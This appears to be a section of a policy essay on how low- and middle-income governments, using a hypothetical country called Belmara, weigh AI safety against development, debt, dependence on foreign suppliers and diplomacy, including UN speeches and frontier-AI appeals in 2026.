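Belmara's finance minister could make a good case for refusing to fund AI oversight. She can estimate how many lives a vaccination programme saves and how many businesses a new power line serves, but nobody can give her a similar estimate for an AI inspectorate. Skilled officials are even scarcer than money, and the digital ministry needs the few it has to move public services online, which could bring large benefits soon. If Belmara waits five years, richer countries will probably have developed better and cheaper tests that it can copy.

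Her argument is strongest for frontier risk, because most of the benefit of making advanced AI safer would go to people in other countries. Belmara has 30 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people. If a measure protected everyone equally, Belmarans would receive this share of the benefit:

30 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.37%

A government that counted only its own people would therefore pay for the measure only if the total benefit exceeded about 270 times the cost. This threshold doesn't apply to protecting Belmara's own power grid or checking its welfare software, because Belmarans would get nearly all the benefit.

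Iluobe and Selvan describe this kind of reasoning as treating AI safety as a luxury good, something a government buys after it has met basic needs. They think the explanation has some merit but is incomplete. They object, among other things, that disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses are already happening. This is a good answer to the claim that AI harms are distant, but malaria and power cuts are also current problems, so it doesn't show that AI oversight is the best use of the next million dollars.

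They also argue that politics and institutions affect how far a government has to choose between safety and growth. Optimistic talk about AI can hide the technology's limits, and large technology companies influence which issues governments take up. If so, a government may believe it has weighed safety against growth when it has mostly heard one side. That would make its decision less trustworthy, though it could still be right.

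Their best argument concerns decisions that are hard to reverse. Once a government has bought equipment, adopted standards and trained its staff on one system, changing course is expensive. Suppose Belmara could test its welfare software for US$100,000 before signing a contract, while replacing the software later would cost US$3 million. If the test reliably finds serious faults, it is worth paying for when the chance of a fault that would force a replacement is above:

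100,000 ÷ 3,000,000 ≈ 3.3%

The calculation leaves out the pensioners' losses, and including them would strengthen the case for testing. Waiting makes more sense for decisions that are easy to undo, such as a trial of a chatbot that gives government offices' opening hours.

Public debt is another reason to spend little. According to the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026), debt leaves many governments little room for costly AI industrial policies, though the think tank still sees an opportunity in adopting AI, partly through better governance. Debt is therefore a better reason to cancel a national computing centre than to cancel a US$100,000 software test.

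Poverty also does not explain much of the difference between governments. Egypt's income per person is about three times Rwanda's, but Iluobe and Selvan rated Rwanda's AI strategy medium-high on safety and Egypt's low. Giving AI safety low priority may be a sensible response to poverty in some countries and have different causes in others.

### Elections, regime type and state capacity

Competitive elections could lead a government to prioritise AI safety because people harmed by AI can complain to legislators, journalists can publicise the harm and the opposition can campaign on it. A ruler who faces no real opposition can overrule a reluctant finance ministry and plan beyond the next election, but may also want to use AI to monitor critics. It is therefore unclear in theory which kind of government is more likely to prioritise AI safety.

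Iluobe and Selvan found that African governments emphasise development despite having different incomes, political systems and state capacity. They did not test whether any of these conditions affects how seriously a government takes safety. Four of the countries they studied show that regime type, at least, has no simple effect:

| Recent presidential election | Strategy rated medium-high on safety | Strategy rated low on safety |
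|---|---|---|
| An opposition candidate won | Ghana (2024) | Senegal (2024) |
| The president won about 90% of the official vote or more | Rwanda (2024) | Egypt (2023) |

Four chosen cases cannot show that regime type never matters. It may have more influence on which risks a government addresses. For example, an authoritarian government might eagerly regulate deepfakes because the rules would also help it silence critics. Its strategy could then get a good safety rating even if it left police facial recognition unregulated.

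Elections might also affect when governments act. A politician who fears a faked video of herself has most reason to act shortly before a vote, and the activists who went to court in Kenya cited the danger to the 2027 election. If elections have this effect, governments should tend to adopt rules on faked campaign material in the year or so before one. Those rules would be weak evidence that a government cares about faulty welfare software, and even weaker evidence that it cares about losing control of AI.

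In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026), of Fudan University in Shanghai, explain countries' AI policies mainly by state capacity. They argue that a country's infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulatory institutions limit which AI policies it can choose, and that ideology and strategy matter only within those limits. Africa, for instance, has about 260 data centres, less than 6% of the American total.

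Cai and Guan sort governments into four types. Most African Union members put development first, while ASEAN countries try to balance competing rules. India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want to set their own rules. Pacific and Caribbean states mostly work through regional and international bodies.

Capacity surely matters, since a government cannot inspect AI systems without inspectors. But Cai and Guan's measure of capability includes national strategies and data-protection laws, so it already contains part of the policy they use it to explain. Their types are also broad. Most African Union members are in one type, yet the 13 African strategies that Iluobe and Selvan rated range from low to high on safety. Barbados, which co-hosted the UN's safety summit, is in the Caribbean group.

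Capacity probably matters least for the concern test, because a president can express concern without employing any inspectors. Writing an enforceable law takes skilled drafters, and enforcing it takes staff every year, so weak capacity can produce a record like Belmara's even if the president means what she says.

### Does public opinion push governments towards safety?

People in poorer countries tend to be more positive about AI. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. In emerging economies, 57% said they were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies. About 70% of all respondents thought AI needed regulation.

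The survey is only a rough guide to opinion in LMICs. The countries it classes as emerging economies include China and some rich Gulf states. The researchers surveyed people online, so in poorer countries they will have reached too many educated city-dwellers and too few farmers. The results also predate the hacking incidents of 2026, which may have changed some people's minds.

Even a perfect survey of this kind would not show how much people prioritise AI safety, because they can agree that AI needs regulation without having to give anything up. A Belmaran could agree and still want the money spent on her village clinic. We would learn more from a survey that made people divide a budget, as the survey of Pakistani officials did.

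Public opinion may also affect policy too slowly to help. *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* (Reddy, 2026) calls public demand for oversight a "Lagging Brake" because people demand regulation after they see harm, which can take a long time to become visible. Meanwhile, companies invest more and lobby harder, and capable models spread to thousands of users whom regulators struggle to supervise.

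Reddy, who writes for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, sets out these causes in a diagram but does not test them. His account fits Downs's issue-attention cycle fairly well, except that Reddy worries about the delay before people become alarmed and Downs about how soon they lose interest. Researchers could test Reddy's account by checking whether, and how soon, governments pass AI rules after public concern rises. They would also need to rule out that ministers had caused that concern.

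### What dependence costs

Most countries rely on a few foreign suppliers for advanced AI. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. That leaves about 5% for everyone else, including rich countries such as Japan and Britain.

Uppsala University (2026) describes the resulting choice for mid-sized economies. They can adopt foreign systems and risk losing access to services or being refused the most advanced capabilities. Or they can limit adoption and risk falling behind economically and militarily. Like Leicht, the university suggests a third option, in which several of these countries pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build frontier models. Belmara has little to contribute to such a project, so for now it can only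 choose between the first two.

Dependence on a larger power's companies can discourage a government from regulating AI even if no foreign official makes a threat. Suppose a country, Belmara, stores its tax records on an American company's cloud, and the company is considering building a data centre there. The digital minister drafts a rule requiring outside tests of AI systems. The company's local manager tells her that head office may choose a neighbouring country instead. The minister cannot tell whether this is true, but she removes the rule because she would be blamed if the data centre went elsewhere.

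Larger powers sometimes apply pressure openly. In June 2025 President Donald Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. The timing is strong evidence that the pressure worked, and most LMICs are in a weaker position than Canada. But a tax takes money directly from American companies. The American government might object less to a rule requiring Belmaran agencies to test the software they buy, especially if the rule also applied to Chinese and local suppliers.

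Access to the most advanced models is also becoming a matter of diplomacy. At their June 2026 summit, the leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). If such a scheme starts, its effect would depend on the conditions of entry. A government that wants to join may hesitate to criticise American companies, but it could also have to improve its own security to qualify, which would be good for safety.

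Rivalry between larger powers can also make safety seem like a handicap. Reddy calls it "creative insecurity" when outside threats lead a country to spend heavily on its own technology. Each country's progress makes its rivals feel less secure, so they spend more too. The same insecurity makes governments unwilling to accept binding limits, and the weak agreements that result give them little reassurance.

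This describes India better than Zambia. Reddy also writes that the two most capable states walked away at the 2025 Paris AI summit, but the signatories listed by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) include China.

### Bargaining between rivals

Competition between American and Chinese companies can also help a smaller country. Suppose a supplier expects to make US$2 million from Belmara's welfare contract, and the test Belmara wants would cost the supplier US$200,000. If Belmara has no alternative supplier, the company can refuse the test and still expect to get the contract. But if a rival is willing to accept the test, a supplier that refuses it risks losing US$2 million to save US$200,000.

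Belmara has this advantage only while it can switch suppliers. After five years on one system, moving the records may cost more than either company would pay to keep the contract. Cai and Guan recommend that agreements with foreign partners include clauses to prevent such lock-in. Belmara could insist on owning its data and keeping it in a format other systems can read, which would protect its bargaining position at little cost.

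Some governments have minerals to bargain with. The Democratic Republic of Congo produces most of the world's cobalt, which is used in batteries, and South Africa also has valuable minerals. Both governments linked their minerals to AI at the UN in September 2026 (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). The Congolese prime minister linked them to AI infrastructure, and South Africa's foreign minister linked them to processing more minerals and developing more technology in Africa.

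Neither government appears to have asked for safety tests in exchange for minerals. A country can also use its bargaining power to get chips, jobs or a lower price, so safety competes with these goals. Cai and Guan expect developing countries to cooperate on affordable computing power, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services, all of which mainly concern access to AI.

### What governments asked for in September 2026

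The speeches collected by Jahangir and Hendrix help to show what LMIC governments wanted once the hacking incidents and the warnings from AI laboratories had become public:

| Government | Position | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | A UN convention on AI is "long overdue" | Common rules |
| Pakistan | It takes calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but pacing must not become "gatekeeping" | Safety and access |
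| DR Congo | The digital divide must not become an "intelligence divide" | Access |
| South Africa | Africa must help shape the rules | Influence |
| Bangladesh | Poorer countries need technology transfer, skills and affordable access | Access |
| Nigeria | It will not surrender its technological future to "paranoia" | Growth |
| India | Each nation has the right to shape its own AI ecosystem | Autonomy |
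| Argentina | It will not regulate in advance, and will limit the liability of companies operating with AI agents | Investment |

Jahangir and Hendrix chose short passages from long speeches, so a government may have said more about safety than the table suggests. The Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, for example, made clear at the Security Council that the country also wanted influence over standards. Still, Pakistan's is the only one of these eight passages that directly supports slowing the most advanced AI.

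Pakistan's position is the most interesting of the eight because the country acknowledges a frontier risk and sets a condition for its support. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, spoke about misinformation and cyberattacks in September and backed a Chinese-led initiative for cooperation on AI, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). Pakistan can therefore take American warnings seriously without relying on American plans to address them.

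Pakistan returned to both themes at the Security Council on 24 November. Its ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, said that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons and that nobody should use AI to target nuclear command systems, according to Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026). According to the Turkish news report *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*, he added that countries must not use technological security as a pretext for blocking others' access to technology.

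Two speeches in two months are some evidence of sustained concern, although both were to the same body. Pakistan also has an unusual reason to worry, since it and its rival India both have nuclear weapons. A government without nuclear weapons might share Pakistan's views on access but have much less interest in military AI.

Nigeria's speech contrasts sharply with its AI strategy, which takes safety seriously. Vice-President Kashim Shettima delivered the line about paranoia on behalf of the president, though he also mentioned that people could use AI to wage war. The government may see no contradiction, because it can support risk assessment at home while suspecting that foreign alarm about AI will become a reason to hold Nigeria back.

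Argentina is openly competing for investment by promising tax incentives and light regulation, so its neighbours may fear losing companies if they adopt stricter rules. A researcher could check whether Brazil's deputies mention Argentina when they debate their AI bill. If they don't, competition between the two countries may matter less than it seems.

Singapore, though not a low- or middle-income country, made the most direct proposal on safety. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, according to the Straits Times article *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. In a framework convention, states agree on general duties and negotiate the details later, as they did with the climate convention of 1992. Poorer countries could join early and help write the later agreements, but these might take years.

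The United States seems unlikely to help. Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, said in Singapore on 13 October that international institutions should not be in charge of cybersecurity, and that "trusted and willing partners" should shape it instead. A convention without the United States could still help members agree on tests for the AI systems they buy, but it would have little influence over how American companies build those systems.

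### Which LMICs backed the call for control?

On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal for tighter control of advanced AI. The text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland, calls for companies to adopt mandatory testing before releasing a model, and for UN members to "explore" creating an international institution. The Straits Times reports that more than 20 countries and the EU signed the appeal, and describes it as a call for binding government oversight, which is stronger than what the text proposes. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the appeal is not binding, creates no agency and does not say which capabilities should trigger action.

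At its launch, the appeal had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Five of the countries were middle-income by the World Bank's recent income groups. Kenya was lower-middle-income, and Kazakhstan, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye were upper-middle-income. No low-income country signed, and neither did the United States, China, Britain or France.

Earlier statements on AI attracted more LMICs. Computer Weekly lists the signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, and the Canadian prime minister's list covers the Paris statement on inclusive AI:

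| Statement | Main subject | LMICs that signed, leaving out China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Risks from frontier AI | 9: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye, Ukraine |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive AI | At least 17, including Brazil, Cambodia, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal and South Africa |
| Nordic appeal, September 2026 | Control of frontier AI | 5: Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa, Türkiye |

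These signatures may not show that LMIC governments like inclusion and dislike control. The first two statements came out of summits, where host governments had invited delegations and had time to persuade them. Some governments may not have heard about the Nordic appeal before its launch, and it was open to further signatures. Nine LMICs also signed the Bletchley Declaration, so a focus on frontier risk does not necessarily put them off.

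Signing a joint statement is weak evidence that a government prioritises AI safety. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 27 governments and the EU agreed to work together to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. More than two years later, the Nordic appeal still left such thresholds undefined. Cai and Guan argue that getting developing countries to sign is easy, and that real inclusion means enabling them to evaluate models and regulate what they buy.

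Kenya's President Ruto signed the Nordic appeal, and 16 days later the Senate committee advised dropping the country's own AI bill. Different parts of the state made these decisions, but the costs would also fall on different companies. Testing American models before their release would cost American companies money, whereas the bill would have imposed duties on Kenyan start-ups. A government can sincerely want that testing and still hesitate to regulate its own start-ups.

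### Safety, access or both?

The Nordic appeal combined the two aims by calling for stronger oversight without widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, and for trusted evaluation to be available in every region. A Kenyan official could support it because she feared dangerous models, because she wanted Kenyan laboratories to receive equipment and training, or both.

BRICS is a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. In a statement on AI at their July 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, its leaders called for the UN to be at the centre of global AI governance, and stressed national sovereignty and access to technology as well as managing risks. South Africa belongs to BRICS and also signed the Nordic appeal, so its government evidently sees no need to choose between a Western-led initiative and one that includes China.

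Some kinds of access help safety more than others. Access to cheaper chips mainly helps a country use or build AI. If its officials can examine a model before release, they can find faults that matter locally. A seat on a standards body could serve either purpose, depending on what the delegate argues for. A government that asks for testers and laboratories therefore gives better evidence of concern for safety than one that asks only for computing power.

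The aims conflict when a safety measure restricts who can use a model. Suppose a developer finds that its new model is very good at breaking into banks' computer systems, and offers it only to governments and companies in ten rich countries so they can repair their systems first. Criminals would find it harder to get the model, but Belmara's banks would also have to wait for protection. Belmara's government could fairly call this gatekeeping and still take the danger seriously. It could ask for its central bank to receive a list of the weaknesses the model finds when the rich countries' banks do, without asking for the model itself.
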